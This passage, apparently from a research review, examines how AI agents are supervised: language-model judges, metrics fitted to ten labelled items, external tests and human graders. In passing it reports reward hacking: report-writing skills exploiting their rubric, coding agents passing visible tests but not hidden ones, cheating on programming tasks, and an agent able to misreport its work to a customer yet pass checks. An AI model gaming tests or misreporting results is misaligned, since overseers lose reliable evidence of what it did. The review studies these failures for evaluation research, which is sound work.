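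Revision with a rubric therefore closed most of the gap to the expert, while revision without feedback made experts' skills worse. The two results are only roughly comparable, because a vague skill has more room to improve than an expert's and less expert knowledge to lose. The same kind of rubric both guided the revisions and scored the results, so any quality it left out would have affected neither.

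Models can apply a detailed rubric much as people do. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a judge based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, given the rubric and evidence from the software environment, agreed with human labels on 96.9% of 732 rubric items from 60 submissions. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between Claude Opus 4.8's scores and human experts' average scores on 50 steps of agents' work.

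High agreement on single items can still leave many faulty overall verdicts. The submissions in *Continual Learning Exam* had about 12 items each. If the judge's errors were independent, it would make at least one mistake on about a third of the submissions. The errors probably cluster in difficult submissions, which would lower that share. High agreement also doesn't show that a judge is as strict with its own work as with others' work, since Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even on criteria that people had written.

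In both studies, people decided beforehand what the judge should look for. Zhong's self-grading models had no such guidance. More careful judging could not have shown which model was right, because nobody had specified what the answers were for.

### How few outside labels are enough

A developer with few labels could use them to build an automatic judge instead of scoring every attempt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Who Grades the Grader?* with a reference set of only ten items. Their system combines small detectors that each check for one kind of fault, and searches for a combination that agrees with the ten known verdicts. It also uses the degree of consensus on unlabelled work. The system then uses the resulting metric to select which skills an agent keeps, while continuing to search for better detectors.

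They compared the ten-item version with the same skill system using the best supervision available, either ground truth or an existing rubric. On programming, database queries and report writing, the ten-item version achieved 88% to 110% of the improvement that the best supervision produced. If the best supervision raised success by 20 points, for example, the ten-item version would raise it by 17.6 to 22 points.

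However, the method used outside information beyond the ten items. The researchers audited the metric with a second set of labels that the search never saw. The report-writing skills also evolved to exploit their rubric, which an independent judge exposed. After the researchers added a detector for this problem, another judge compared the new reports with those from before the skills evolved, and preferred the new ones in 77% of the pairs with a clear winner. When the researchers removed the safeguards that tied the metric to its reference items, the metric stopped detecting anything useful.

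Such audits matter because ten reference items can eliminate many bad metrics but cannot establish that the remaining one is strict enough. Suppose five of the ten items are failures and a metric catches all five. A metric that misses 45% of failures would still do this about 5% of the time, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with the same confidence, the metric would have to catch about 60 failures in a row. The risk of accepting a lax metric grows when a search tries many combinations, because some will match the ten verdicts by luck.

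### Outside information in systems that judge themselves

Small amounts of outside information appear in most systems that use self-judgement, often at a stage other than the reward:

| Work | Outside information | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Human rankings of answers; comparisons by Claude 2 | Teaching the model to grade; deciding when to stop |
| Rahman and colleagues | Answer key; worked examples with verified answers | Selecting questions; preparing a Llama model for training |
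| He and colleagues | Known answers | Finding the step at which label-free training collapses |
| Sumyk and Kosovan | Labelled outcomes for a third of their tasks | Correcting the judge's verdicts |
| Wu and colleagues | Test results; correct repairs | Main reward; evidence for the judge |
| Han and colleagues | Official results on other tasks | Improving the judge's instructions |
| Barzdukas and colleagues | Votes from other models | Identifying biased verdicts |
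| Lin and colleagues | Contents of files and applications | Evidence for the judge |

People also wrote most of the tasks and much of the text the models first learned from, so a strict ban on outside information would rule out every system here. In practice, the systems differ in whether anything in the loop can contradict the model when it is wrong. In Zhou's main experiment, nothing could contradict the model during training, and accuracy did not improve. Lin and colleagues' agent also received no outcome labels, but its judge could open a spreadsheet and find an empty cell.

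### The case against external supervision

External supervision often takes a lot of work to build. Li and colleagues inspected each of their 507 tasks by hand. They discarded requests with several defensible outcomes because their method needs one correct final state, which much real work doesn't have. Park and Choi add that a measure of progress for one business may not suit another, so developers can't simply reuse it.

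Measuring real visitors is also slower and noisier than measuring Park and Choi's simulated ones. Suppose a change raises a page's true sign-up rate from 10% to 10.5%, and 1,000 people see each version. In over a third of such comparisons, the better page will get no more sign-ups than the old one by chance, and a rule that accepts only measured gains would reject a real improvement. The rule would also reject useful maintenance that leaves sign-ups unchanged, and any plan that has to lower sign-ups before raising them.

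Tests can miss failures. On 477 of the ThinkingBox tasks, the checks don't cover the agent's final message, so an agent could make the correct change, misreport it to the customer and still pass. Park and Choi cite *SpecBench*, in which coding agents did better on visible tests than on hidden ones, and the difference grew steeply with task length. Tests hold the standard fixed, but their gaps also remain, so a policy trained on them can learn to pass without doing the work.

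Tests can also reject correct work, and a model's judgement can sometimes correct this. *Grading the Grader* (2026) examined programs that compare data-analysis agents' answers with an answer key. A better method of extracting answers from the agents' output raised a strict grader's acceptance rate for right answers by 60 percentage points. A more lenient grader based on a language model accepted 70 of 72 right answers, and the researchers found no wrong answers among those it accepted.

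A model judge may be enough on its own when the record contains the evidence. Park and Choi cite *EvilGenie*, a study of cheating on programming tasks, in which a judge was highly effective at catching the cheating and hidden tests added little. Hippo's results on web tasks also support this, because a model's diagnosis identified undeserved successes that the official checker had accepted.

A fixed test can also limit how far an agent improves. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes the test as "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". The researchers let the evaluator develop along with the agent so that the standard keeps rising. But a changing evaluator needs something to keep it accurate, and for mathematical proofs they used human grades.

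Human graders have weaknesses too. Park and Choi cite research on online experiments in which, by some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas experts found plausible failed to help or did harm. If people reward what looks convincing, a policy could learn to convince them, much as Zhou's policy learned to convince other models. More human labels would not fix this if the graders shared mistaken beliefs.

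The difficulty increases when the model knows more than its supervisors. One proposed response is debate, in which models argue so that a weaker judge can find the truth. Another is to study weak-to-strong generalisation, or how a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. Park and Choi's results suggest a limit to any method that only improves the judge, because even the best argument about a web page cannot establish how visitors will respond.

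A supervisor does not always have to be as capable as the model. Park and Choi's sign-up counter, a simple formula with four inputs, supervised the agent better than a strong language model did because it measured the result instead of assessing the work. The lack of a capable supervisor matters most for tasks such as long-term plans or new scientific theories, where the result may take years to appear and someone has to judge the work before then.
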